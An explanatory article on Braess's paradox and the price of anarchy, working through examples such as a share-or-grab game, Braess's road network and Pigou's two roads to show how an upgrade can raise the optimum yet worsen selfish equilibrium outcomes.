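# When an upgrade raises a system's optimum but lowers its performance under selfish play

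## What does it mean for an upgrade to raise the optimum and lower the equilibrium?

In many shared systems, no one directs the users, and each user's result depends on what the others do. Drivers pick their own routes, for example, and firms set their own prices. Engineers usually judge an upgrade to such a system by the best result it makes possible, but users may never reach that result because each looks after itself. An upgrade can therefore raise the best possible result while making the actual one worse. In the best-known case, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that an extra road can lengthen the journeys of the drivers it should help, as Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2015) recount in *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points to work on the same effect in internet traffic and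 power grids.

An upgrade can raise the optimum and lower the equilibrium even with only two players who have two actions each. Explaining why requires a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

### Players, equilibria and the optimum

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. For example, the players might be two commuters whose actions are to take a bridge or a tunnel, and each commuter's cost is their travel time. The social cost is the sum of all players' costs (where players earn benefits instead, the sum is the total welfare). The optimum is the best total a planner could reach by choosing every player's action.

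In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own action. If the bridge and the tunnel are equally fast and each slows down when two cars use it, then one commuter on each is such an equilibrium. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have won by showing the other side. The game does have a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks its action at random and can't do better on average by changing only its own odds. In this case, each player shows heads half the time. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

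Road traffic needs a version of equilibrium for very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on congestion. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every route in use is at least as fast as any other available route. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) illustrates this with an example that the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. Two roads join the same two places. The long one always takes an hour, and the short one takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The short road is never slower than the long one, so everyone takes it and travels for an hour. A planner who sent half the drivers each way would cut the average to three quarters of an hour.

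Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4/3, the price of anarchy of this small network. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed this measure, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. A value of 1 means that selfish play adds no social cost, and researchers have proved upper bounds on the measure for many kinds of system.

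Real players may never find an equilibrium, and no fast algorithm is known for finding one in general. Partly for this reason, *Braess's Paradox in Wireless Networks* (Dinitz and Parter, 2013) also studies no-regret behaviour. A player's regret over many rounds is the average payoff it would have got from its best single fixed action, with the others' play unchanged, minus the average payoff it did get. Behaviour is no-regret when every player's regret shrinks towards zero. In the paper's wireless game, a link gets 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a failed one and 0 for silence. Because a link could get 0 by always staying silent, a link without regret must average about 0 or better, so at least about half of its attempts succeed. Every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is also no-regret behaviour, so a result that holds for all no-regret behaviour holds for equilibria too.

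### What counts as an upgrade

An upgrade either adds options or improves the results of existing ones. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2005), in *More strategies, more Nash equilibria*, define adding options precisely as a change in which each player keeps all its old actions and every combination of those actions gives the same payoffs as before. The other kind of upgrade leaves the available actions unchanged but improves their results, for instance by making a road faster at every level of traffic. The distinction is not sharp, since Fujishige and colleagues describe a newly built road as one whose travel cost has dropped from infinity to zero.

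Better information also fits this definition, though less obviously. A commuter with a traffic forecast can take the bridge if the forecast is clear and the tunnel otherwise, a plan they couldn't follow without the forecast. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that more information gives a player more strategies, and that any gain in strategies can be represented as a gain in information.

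An upgrade in this sense cannot lower the optimum. Whatever pattern of choices was best before is still available, and its result is no worse than it was, so a planner can always fall back on it. In symbols, let *S* be the set of possible patterns of choices before the upgrade and *W* the total welfare of each. Afterwards the set is *S′*, which contains all of *S*, and the welfare is *W′*, which is at least *W* for every old pattern. Then

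$$\max_{S'} W' \;\ge\; \max_{S} W' \;\ge\; \max_{S} W.$$

The same argument applies in reverse to closures. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) notes that closing a link can never shorten the socially optimal travel time, but may shorten the travel time when drivers choose their routes selfishly.

*A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (Chen, Wang and Yu, 2026) uses a broader definition of improvement that includes a fall in demand as well as a fall in costs. A fall in demand changes who plays rather than what the players can do, but it can backfire in a similar way. Fujishige and colleagues construct a network with three groups of travellers in which the middle group, two units of traffic, stays at home. The first group then moves onto a road that the third group, of size *M*, had been using at no cost. The total cost goes from 6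 to *M* + 2, which is a rise whenever *M* is above 4.

### Why one player is safe and several are not

*A knowledge curse* (Basu and Weibull, 2024) illustrates the one-player case with Robinson Crusoe. For a rational person alone on an island, the equilibrium and the optimum are the same, and a new discovery can't hurt him because he can ignore it if it doesn't help.

With two people on the island, each can still ignore the discovery but can't make the other ignore it. The argument about the optimum doesn't carry over to selfish play, because it relied on returning to the old pattern of choices, and selfish players stay in that pattern only if nobody gains by leaving it. A new option can give someone a reason to leave, and a selfish player doesn't consider the harm this does to others.

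Bade and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the enlarged game that uses only old actions was already an equilibrium of the original game. Adding actions can therefore change the set of equilibria only by destroying old ones or by creating new ones in which at least one player uses a new action. A fall in equilibrium performance must come from one or both of these changes.

In a strictly competitive game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an extra action never hurts the player who receives it. Each player's equilibrium payoff in such a game equals the most that player can guarantee against any opponent, and having more actions cannot reduce that amount. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, set this result as an exercise, along with finding examples of other games where it fails.

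The forum post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* gives a rough estimate of how often extra choice hurts in games with no special structure, using simulated games with random payoffs. Deleting one of a player's actions raised that player's own average equilibrium payoff in usually less than a third of the games, and the other player's in about half. These are individual payoffs, not totals, and payoffs on roads and in markets are not random. Still, the simulation suggests that the effect is not limited to hand-picked examples.

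### Share or grab

Two players have a common resource that they can only share, and each gets 3. Then someone invents a way to grab it. A player who grabs while the other shares gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. If both grab, they spoil most of the resource and get 1 each. In the table, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 8 |
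| **Player 1 grabs** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a sharer, grabbing yields 8 and sharing yields 3. Against a grabber, grabbing yields 1 and sharing yields 0. Grabbing is a dominant action because it is better whatever the other player does. As Nash observed, no equilibrium can involve an action that another dominates in this way, so both players grab in equilibrium, even if they can randomise. No-regret learning over many rounds leads to the same result. Sharing yields at least 1 less than grabbing in every round, so a player's average regret is at least the fraction of rounds in which it shares, and that fraction must go to zero as the regret does.

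The comparison comes down to four numbers:

| Total for both players | Before grab exists | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimum** | 6 | 8 |
| **Equilibrium** | 6 | 2 |

Grab increases what the pair could achieve. The optimum of 8 gives everything to one player, but two players who took turns grabbing would average 4 each, more than the 3 they had before. They end up with 1 each because nothing makes either player share when it is the other's turn to grab.

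Whether the upgrade hurt the players depends on the bottom row, where the equilibrium falls from 6 to 2. The top row shows only that the optimum rises from 6 to 8. The price of anarchy compares the numbers within a column (the fraction is inverted for welfare, with the optimum on top), and it rises from 1 to 4. It can also rise when the players gain. Had the optimum risen from 6 to 20 and the equilibrium from 6 to 8, the price of anarchy would have risen to 2.5. Dinitz and Parter remark that much of the earlier work on wireless games compared equilibria with the optimum of a single game. Their own study compares the equilibria of two games, with and without the new technology.

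Once grab exists, the game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's dominant action leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Basu and Weibull describe a similar game. Their players start with two actions and get 53 each in equilibrium, until the discovery of a third action, also dominant, lowers their payoffs to 1 each. The best total in that game stays at 106. In share-or-grab the best total rises, which gives a planner good reason to welcome the new action, yet the players still end up worse off.

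An upgrade can also lower the equilibrium total by improving an action the players already have. Suppose they could always grab, but grabbing yielded only 2 against a sharer and −1 each if both grabbed. Sharing is then dominant and the total is 6. If grabbing improves so that it yields 8 and 1 instead, as in the table above, the equilibrium total drops from 6 to 2, even though no player's payoff has fallen in any cell.

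Both players lose in this game, so the upgrade is easy to judge. In other games, some players may lose even though the total improves. Chen and colleagues describe one group of users who can take either a route made up of links *a* and *b* or a separate link *c*, while a second group has to use *b*. Improving *a* may lead some of the first group to switch to the route through *b*, which leaves the second group worse off. Chen and colleagues, like Fujishige and colleagues before them, use the term "strong" Braess paradox whenever at least one group or player is worse off at equilibrium, even if the total has improved.

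### When there is more than one equilibrium

Share-or-grab has one equilibrium before the upgrade and one after. Many games have several equilibria, so "the equilibrium got worse" can mean that the worst one got worse, that the best one got worse, or that every new one is worse than every old one.

Changing one payoff in the game separates these claims. Suppose a grabber gets only 2 against a sharer, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two sharers now have no reason to change, since 3 beats 2, so the old equilibrium survives with its total of 6. Two grabbers have no reason to change either, since 1 beats 0, so grabbing is also an equilibrium, with a total of 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player shares half the time and the total averages 3. The worst equilibrium has fallen from 6 to 2, while the best is still 6. Whether anyone is worse off depends on which equilibrium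 the players reach. A trusted announcement that everybody should go on sharing might be enough to keep them at the best one, because nobody would gain by disobeying it.

The best equilibrium can also get worse while the worst one improves. Bade and colleagues present a game with two pure equilibria, worth 2 and 6 in total, and add an action that dominates the old ones. Both old equilibria disappear, and the only equilibrium in the new game pays each player 4, for a total of 8, so the players gain in their version. If that payoff were 2.5 instead of 4, the new action would still be dominant, but the total would be 5. The upgrade would then help players who had been at the equilibrium worth 2 and hurt those who had been at the one worth 6.

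The full claim holds in the original share-or-grab game, where every new equilibrium is worse than every old one. An announcement can't help there, because no equilibrium as good as the old one remains. Dinitz and Parter found wireless upgrades of both kinds. One keeps every old equilibrium and adds a worse one, while another makes even the best no-regret behaviour after the upgrade worse than the worst before it.

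Roads can show the milder pattern when the model follows individual vehicles over time. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016) gives an example in which removing one link cuts the travel cost of the worst equilibrium from 6 to 2, which is also the optimum. With the link in place, the best equilibrium also has a cost of 2, and no one uses the link once traffic has settled into the worst one. In the standard model, which has very many drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, the three claims are equivalent. Roughgarden explains that all Wardrop equilibria of a given network have the same cost, so comparing one travel time before the new road with one after it shows whether drivers are worse off.

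## How can a new road make every driver slower?

Dietrich Braess was 29 when he found the paradox named after him. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, trace the work to a seminar that W. Knödel gave in Münster in 1967. Braess wanted to show that when each driver looks for the best route, the resulting traffic pattern can differ from the one that is best for drivers overall. He had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics and didn't know the existing research on traffic, including John Wardrop's 1952 paper on equilibrium. He later called this lucky in his slides *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*. His article appeared in German in 1968, and J. D. Murchland introduced it to English-speaking readers in a short note in 1970.

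### Braess's network

The network has a start S, a destination T and two junctions, A and B. Drivers can go through A or through B. The links from S to A and from B to T are fast when empty but slow down sharply as traffic grows, and each takes 10*x* when *x* units of traffic use it. The links from A to T and from S to B are slow even when empty, but traffic adds little delay, and each takes 50 + *x*. Six units of traffic travel from S to T. Three take each route, and every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83.

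Now a fifth road opens from A to B, taking 10 + *x*. The first driver to try the route S–A–B–T needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70, a saving of 13. Others follow, filling the two links that clog easily, until no route is faster than any other. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of the 1968 article, shows that traffic settles at two units on each of the three routes. The links that clog easily then carry four units each and take 40. The old routes now take 40 + 52 = 92, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Every trip takes 9 longer than before the road opened, and no driver can save time by changing route.

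### The textbook version

Most later accounts use simpler numbers. Roughgarden (2002), in *Selfish Routing*, has one unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers, and these costs:

| Link | Cost |
|---|---|
| S to A | *x* |
| A to T | 1 |
| S to B | 1 |
| B to T | *x* |
| A to B (the new shortcut) | 0 |

Without the shortcut, half the drivers take each route, and each driver's travel time is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. With it, a driver at A can reach T through B in time *x*, which is never more than the direct link's travel time of 1. Likewise, going from S to B through A is never slower than going directly. So everyone takes S–A–B–T, with a travel time of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A driver who went back to an old route would also take 2, so nobody has a reason to switch. If the times are in hours, the shortcut lengthens everyone's commute from 90 minutes to two hours.

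The optimum, however, stays at 3/2. A planner who controlled every driver could do no better than to split them evenly as before and leave the shortcut empty. The example is less troubling than it looks, because such a planner would have had no reason to build the road. *Braess' Paradox in a Transportation Two-Terminal Network* (Taguchi, 1982) points out that Braess's original network has the same limitation.

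### A road that a planner would want

Raising the two constant travel times from 1 to 1.4 makes the shortcut useful. Without it, half the drivers still take each route, and each trip takes 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.90, which is also the optimum.

With the shortcut, suppose that a share *z* of the drivers uses it and the rest divide evenly between the old routes. Each link that clogs then carries (1 + *z*)/2 of the traffic, and each constant link carries (1 − *z*)/2. As there is one unit of traffic, the social cost equals the average cost per driver:

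$$C(z) = 2\left(\frac{1+z}{2}\right)^2 + 1.4\,(1-z).$$

The average journey time is lowest at *z* = 0.4, where it equals 0.98 + 0.84 = 1.82. A planner could therefore cut it from 1.90 to 1.82 by sending 40% of the drivers over the shortcut. But when drivers choose for themselves, they all take the shortcut, because the part of the journey they skip takes 1.4 and the part that replaces it never takes more than 1. The shortcut is therefore a dominant action, like grabbing in the share-or-grab game, and every driver's journey takes 2.00.

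| | Without the shortcut | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimum** | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| **Equilibrium** | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The shortcut improves the optimum and worsens the equilibrium for any constant cost *c* strictly between 1 and 1.5, not only for 1.4. Before the shortcut, both the optimum and the equilibrium are *c* + 1/2. If *c* is between 1 and 2, a planner would send a share *c* − 1 of the drivers over the shortcut, which lowers the optimum by (*c* − 1)²/2. The new equilibrium in that range is always 2, which is more than *c* + 1/2 when *c* is below 1.5.

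Outside that range, at least one of the two changes disappears. When *c* is between 0.5 and 1, the shortcut still slows everyone down, but a planner would have no use for it. Between 1.5 and 2, the old routes are slow enough that drivers gain from the shortcut even though they overuse it. When *c* is 2 or more, a planner would also send everyone over the shortcut, so selfish drivers reach the optimum.

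Taguchi published a similar example with five units of traffic. The new link lowers the optimal total travel time from 87.5 to 85, but it raises each driver's equilibrium travel time from 17.5 to 19, for a total of 95.

Not every driver shares the planner's gain. At the optimum of the 1.4 network, the travel time is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.40 on the shortcut but 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.10 on the old routes. The drivers on the old routes, more than half of the total, would be worse off than before the road opened, and even slightly worse off than at the selfish equilibrium. Roughgarden gives a starker case based on Pigou's two roads, in which the optimum sends a few drivers on a trip almost twice as long as the one they would choose, to ease congestion for the rest.

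Braess instead defined the optimal pattern as the one that makes the longest journey as short as possible, though he left traffic planners to choose between that measure and the average. By his measure, the shortcut in the 1.4 network brings no improvement, because the longest journey can be held to 1.90 only if nobody uses the shortcut. The shortcut can still lower the average to 1.82, and drivers could share that gain by taking turns, each using it on two days out of five.

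### Why too many drivers take the shortcut

A driver who joins a road is delayed and also delays the drivers already there. On a road with cost function ℓ(*x*), the driver's own delay is ℓ(*x*), and the extra delay to the others is *x*ℓ′(*x*), the number of drivers times the amount by which each slows down. Roughgarden shows that, for the usual kinds of cost function, traffic is at the optimum when every route in use has the lowest sum of these two delays. Selfish drivers compare routes only by their own delay.

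In the 1.4 network, half the drivers are on each old route when the shortcut opens. Suppose one of them, already at A, turns off towards B. The driver replaces a link that costs 1.4 with one that costs 0.5, saving 0.9. But half of all the drivers use the link from B to T, and the newcomer slows each of them slightly. Those delays add up to 0.5, so the first drivers to take the shortcut each lower the social cost by about 0.4.

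As more drivers switch from both old routes, traffic builds up on the links that are prone to congestion, so each switch saves less time and delays others more. Once 40% of the drivers have switched, the next switch saves that driver 0.7 but adds a total of 0.7 to the others' travel time. A planner minimizing total travel time would stop there, but the remaining drivers consider only their own saving, so they all switch too. The last ones save 0.4 each, and each adds a total of 1 to the others' travel time. Every driver ends up slower because everyone else's switches delay them by more than their own switch saves.

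In the textbook version, with constant travel times of 1, the first driver to switch saves 0.5 but adds a total of 0.5 to the other drivers' times. Using the shortcut never reduces total travel time, so the optimum does not change.

*Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026) gives exact conditions for the paradox to occur at some volume of traffic in a four-junction network where travel time on every link rises linearly with traffic. If the network is symmetrical, like Braess's, there are two conditions. The links leading to and from the shortcut must slow down more with each extra driver than the links it bypasses. On empty roads, the shortcut and the link after it must also be quicker than the single link they replace. When both conditions hold, the shortcut draws drivers onto links where each of them causes more delay. Braess's network easily meets both. An extra unit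 of traffic adds 10 to the travel time on the links leading to and from the shortcut and only 1 on the others, and on empty roads the shortcut and the link after it take 10, compared with 50 for the link they replace.

### What selfish drivers do minimise

Drivers in these networks increase total travel time, but their choices do minimise another quantity, which Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten identified in a 1956 book. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) describes how the three turned the search for a traffic equilibrium into the problem of minimising that quantity, and compared this with mechanics, where a system at rest often solves a minimisation problem too. Braess, unaware of the book, worked out a version of the result himself.

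That quantity is a potential function, now known as the Beckmann potential. If *f* is the traffic on a link and ℓ its cost function, the potential is the sum over all links of

$$\int_0^{f} \ell(x)\,dx.$$

The integral adds up travel times as if drivers joined each link one at a time and each was slowed only by the congestion they found on arrival. The social cost is higher because it counts every driver as slowed by the congestion present once all of them have joined.

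When a few drivers change route, the potential changes by exactly the difference in their own travel times, as Lu and Miller (2026) explain in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*. Any switch that saves the driver time therefore lowers the potential. When the potential is at its minimum, no such switch remains, so the traffic is in a Wardrop equilibrium. The potential is convex (bowl-shaped) as long as extra traffic never makes a road faster, so all Wardrop equilibria of a network have the same total travel time.

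A link that costs *x* contributes *f*² to the social cost but only *f*²/2 to the potential. A constant link contributes the same to both. In the 1.4 network, these are the figures as drivers move to the shortcut:

| Share using the shortcut | Cost of the shortcut route | Cost of an old route | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 1.40 | 2.10 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
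| 80% | 1.80 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The potential falls throughout, from 1.65 to 1.00. The social cost falls at first, returns to its starting value when 80% of the drivers have switched, and ends higher. By abandoning the constant links, the drivers remove 1.4 from both measures. The congestion they create elsewhere adds 1.5 to the social cost but only 0.75 to the potential, which includes congestion at half its true cost. The same thing happens in Braess's network, where the potential falls from 399 to 386 while the total travel time rises from 498 to 552.

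Lu and Miller note that a new road can never raise the lowest possible potential, for the same reason that it can never raise the optimal cost. Selfish drivers minimise the potential, so in that sense they always make full use of an upgrade. But a traffic pattern with a lower potential can have a higher social cost. If every link's cost were proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, the social cost would be twice the potential. Drivers would then minimise both, and no new road of that kind could hurt them.

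Not all traffic has a potential function. Braess noted that the method requires each driver to delay the others as much as they delay him. A truck may hold up a car more than the car holds up the truck, and in such mixed traffic the equilibrium may no longer minimise any single quantity. Where potential functions do exist, they have proved useful well beyond roads. A later survey by Roughgarden describes how Robert Rosenthal, and then Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, made them a standard way to prove that a game has a pure equilibrium.

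Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz made the comparison with mechanics literal by designing a device, which Roughgarden describes, in which a weight hangs from two springs joined end to end by a short string. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the lower spring and the other from the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise. Before the cut, each spring carries the whole weight. Afterwards, the long strings pull tight and the springs hang side by side, so each carries half the weight and stretches half as far. Force corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, and the short string to the shortcut.

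### Improving a road that already exists

Improving an existing road can have the same effect. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) uses the same four-junction layout, but the cross road from A to B is there from the start. The links from S to A and from B to T each take 1 + 6*x* minutes when a fraction *x* of the drivers use them. The links from A to T and from S to B each take 15 + 2*x* minutes, and the cross road initially takes 15 + 2*x* minutes too.

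In that condition, nobody uses the cross road. Half the drivers take each route, which takes 4 + 16 = 20 minutes, while a detour over the cross road would take 4 + 15 + 4 = 23. Engineers then improve the cross road so that it takes 1 + 6*x* minutes, which is faster than before at every level of traffic. The first driver to use it finishes the journey in 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 minutes. Soon everybody uses it, each of the three links on the route takes 7 minutes, and the journey takes 21 minutes instead of 20. Going back to an old route would take 7 + 15 = 22 minutes, so nobody switches back.

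A planner would want to improve this road too. By the same calculation as for the 1.4 network, sending 45% of the drivers over the better cross road would cut the average journey from 20 minutes to just under 18. When drivers choose their own routes, the potential falls from 18 to 12, but their journeys lengthen by a minute. If the cross road deteriorated to its old condition, their journeys would become a minute shorter again.

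## What does the price of anarchy tell us about an upgrade?

The new and improved roads described so far increased drivers' journey times by between 5% and 33%. The price of anarchy limits such losses. Engineers who know what kind of cost functions a network has can use it to work out the most that any upgrade could add to total travel time, even without a map of the roads. The measure is easy to misread, though, because it can also rise when an upgrade makes every driver faster.

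### A ratio for the lack of coordination

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had the internet in mind, where users and service providers act without an authority to manage the traffic. Computer scientists already used ratios to measure how much an algorithm loses by having limited computing power or by having to act before it has all the information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a similar ratio for the loss from a lack of coordination, which they first called the "coordination ratio". *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) credits the present name to a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because players may need some coordination to find the best one.

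In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, users send traffic over parallel links, and each user's cost is the total load on the link it picks. The social cost is the load on the busiest link, whereas research on road traffic mostly uses the sum of all users' costs, as in the examples above. Suppose two users with one unit each choose between two identical links. If both toss a coin, neither can lower its average cost by changing its odds, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1, so the load on the busiest link averages 3/2. A planner would give each user its own link, for a maximum load of 1. The ratio is therefore 3/2, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that it can't be higher on two identical links, however many users there are.

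### Pigou's two roads

Pigou's network has a long road that always takes an hour and a short one that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. Its price of anarchy is 4/3. The loss is larger if the short road clogs more abruptly. Suppose it takes *x*¹⁰ hours. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium, and the journey still takes an hour. But a planner who moved only 21% of the drivers to the long road would cut the short road's travel time to 1/11 of an hour and the average to 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Selfish drivers fill the short road until it is no faster than the long one, and when its travel time rises this steeply, the last few drivers cause most of the delay.

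Pigou's network also gives a general recipe for bad examples. Take any cost function ℓ and any amount of traffic *r*. Put ℓ on one road and give the other road the constant cost ℓ(*r*), so that drivers have no reason to leave the first road even when all of them are on it. The equilibrium costs *r*ℓ(*r*), while a planner could leave *x* units on the first road and move the rest. The Pigou bound is the largest ratio that this recipe can produce:

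$$\alpha=\sup_{\ell,\,r,\,x}\ \frac{r\,\ell(r)}{x\,\ell(x)+(r-x)\,\ell(r)},$$

where ℓ ranges over all the cost functions allowed in the network. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that, under mild conditions on the cost functions, no network does worse than this. A city with thousands of junctions and many origins and destinations has the same worst case as two parallel roads, provided that the kinds of cost function are the same and constant ones are among them.

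For polynomials with no negative coefficients, the worst case is Pigou's network with *x*ᵖ on the short road, where *p* is the highest power allowed:

| Highest power of traffic | Largest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.15 |
| *p* | 1 / (1 − *p*(*p* + 1)^(−(*p*+1)/*p*)) |

Roughgarden notes that transport researchers often use polynomials of degree 4, so 2.15 is the relevant figure for many road models. For large *p*, the bound grows in proportion to *p*/ln *p*, so no single number covers all cost functions. In Pigou's network, the optimal cost tends to 0 as *p* increases, while the equilibrium cost stays at 1.

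Queues have the same problem. A common formula for the delay on a communication link with capacity *u* and traffic *x* is 1/(*u* − *x*), which rises towards infinity as *x* approaches *u*. If total traffic in the network is at most 75% of the smallest link's capacity, Roughgarden's bound on the price of anarchy for such links is 1.5. At 99% the bound is 5.5, and it grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100%.

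These are worst cases, and a particular network's price of anarchy may be far below them. It also depends on the amount of traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) shows that, with polynomial costs, the price of anarchy approaches 1 when traffic is either very light or very heavy.

### Why linear networks never exceed 4/3

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) first proved the bound of 4/3 for linear cost functions, *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are nonnegative. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gave a proof only a few lines long.

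It starts from a fact about Wardrop equilibria that M. J. Smith published in 1979. Let *f* be the equilibrium traffic and *g* any other way of routing the same trips. Now freeze every link's travel time at its equilibrium value. At these frozen times every driver is already on a quickest route, so *g* cannot have a lower total:

$$\sum_e \ell_e(f_e)\,f_e\ \le\ \sum_e \ell_e(f_e)\,g_e .$$

This is called a variational inequality. The left side is the equilibrium's social cost, *C*(*f*). The right side combines the flow *g* with the travel times under *f*, so it can differ from *g*'s true cost, *C*(*g*). We still need to limit how far it can exceed *C*(*g*).

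With linear costs, each link contributes (*af* + *b*)*g* to the right side. A square is never negative, so (*g* − *f*/2)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to *fg* ≤ *g*² + *f*²/4. Substituting this on every link gives

$$C(f)\ \le\ \sum_e (a_e f_e+b_e)\,g_e\ \le\ \sum_e (a_e g_e+b_e)\,g_e+\frac14\sum_e a_e f_e^2\ \le\ C(g)+\frac14\,C(f).$$

Subtracting a quarter of *C*(*f*) from both ends leaves ¾*C*(*f*) ≤ *C*(*g*). This holds for every routing *g*, including the optimum, so *C*(*f*) at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimal value. The argument does not depend on how the links connect.

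In the 1.4 network from the previous section, the average travel time is 2.00 at equilibrium and 1.82 at the optimum. If travel times are frozen at their equilibrium values, the 40% of drivers whom a planner would send over the shortcut take 2.00 and the others take 2.40, for an average of 2.24. This is above 2.00, as Smith's inequality requires. It is also 0.42 above the optimum's actual average of 1.82, which is within the proof's limit of a quarter of 2.00, or 0.50.

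The proof for other cost functions works in the same way, with the Pigou bound in place of the square. By the definition of α, each link satisfies

$$g_e\,\ell_e(g_e)+(f_e-g_e)\,\ell_e(f_e)\ \ge\ \frac{f_e\,\ell_e(f_e)}{\alpha}.$$

Over all links, the first term sums to *C*(*g*) and the right side sums to *C*(*f*)/α. The middle term sums to zero or less by Smith's inequality, so *C*(*g*) is at least *C*(*f*)/α.

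### A cap on the damage

A bound on the price of anarchy compares selfish drivers with a planner in one network. To turn it into a statement about an upgrade, let *E* and *O* be the equilibrium cost and the optimum before the upgrade, *E′* and *O′* the same quantities afterwards, and ρ′ the price of anarchy afterwards. Then

$$E'\ \le\ \rho' O'\ \le\ \rho' O\ \le\ \rho' E .$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of the price of anarchy. The middle one holds because an upgrade cannot increase the optimal total travel time, and the right-hand one holds because selfish drivers never did better than the old optimum. So an upgrade can multiply the total travel time at equilibrium by at most the new price of anarchy. If each road's travel time is linear in its traffic after the upgrade, the total can rise by at most a third, however many roads the upgrade adds. If the travel times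 are polynomials of degree 4, the total can rise to at most 2.15 times its old value.

The textbook version of Braess's paradox reaches the linear cap exactly, since its travel time rises from 3/2 to 2. This requires equality at every step of the chain. Selfish drivers were already at the optimum before the shortcut opened, the shortcut did not improve the optimum, and the new network has the highest price of anarchy possible with linear travel times. An upgrade that improves the optimum makes the middle step a strict inequality, so it must stay below the cap. In Braess's original network, the equilibrium travel time rises by 11%.

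Correa and colleagues point out that their bounds limit the damage from Braess's paradox. Roughgarden uses the same reasoning to show that removing links cannot cut the equilibrium cost by a factor (the Braess ratio) greater than the full network's price of anarchy. Roughgarden and Tardos similarly showed that cutting any of the strings or springs in Cohen and Horowitz's system leaves the weight hanging at least three quarters as far below the support as before.

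For systems measured by benefit, the chain of inequalities is reversed, so the new equilibrium total is at least the old one divided by the new price of anarchy. In share-or-grab, the total fell from 6 to 2 when grabbing was added. The price of anarchy with grabbing is 4, so the total could not have fallen below 6/4 = 1.5.

The cap applies only to total travel time. When all drivers make the same trip, they have the same travel time at equilibrium, so the cap also holds for each driver. When they make different trips, one group's travel time can rise by much more than a third while other groups' times fall.

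### A rising ratio can accompany a faster journey

Suppose that a town has one road, which always takes an hour, and builds a second that takes 0.9*x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. Everyone moves to the new road and arrives in 0.9 hours, six minutes sooner than before. A planner would send only 56% of the drivers that way, for an average of 0.72 hours. The price of anarchy therefore rises from 1 to 0.9/0.72, or about 1.25, even though every driver's trip is shorter.

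Every driver gained from the new road, but the price of anarchy rose because a planner could have used the road to achieve a larger gain. An official who watched only this ratio would wrongly conclude that the road had made things worse. The ratio's denominator is the optimal outcome, which the upgrade improved but no driver experiences. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) describes the two parts of the ratio as a realizable outcome and a hypothetical benchmark.

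Since the equilibrium cost is the price of anarchy times the optimum, the exact relation between the two networks is

$$\frac{E'}{E}=\frac{\rho'}{\rho}\times\frac{O'}{O},$$

where ρ is the old price of anarchy. Drivers lose only if the price of anarchy rises by a larger factor than the optimum falls. It follows that a harmful upgrade always raises the price of anarchy, and that an upgrade which leaves it the same or lowers it is safe. A rise alone settles nothing, as four examples show:

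| Upgrade | Equilibrium cost | Optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road costing 0.9*x* beside a road costing 1 | 1 → 0.90 | 1 → 0.72 | 1 → 1.25 |
| Road costing *x* beside a road costing 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.75 | 1 → 1.33 |
| Shortcut in the 1.4 network | 1.90 → 2.00 | 1.90 → 1.82 | 1 → 1.10 |
| Shortcut in the textbook network | 1.50 → 2.00 | 1.50 → 1.50 | 1 → 1.33 |

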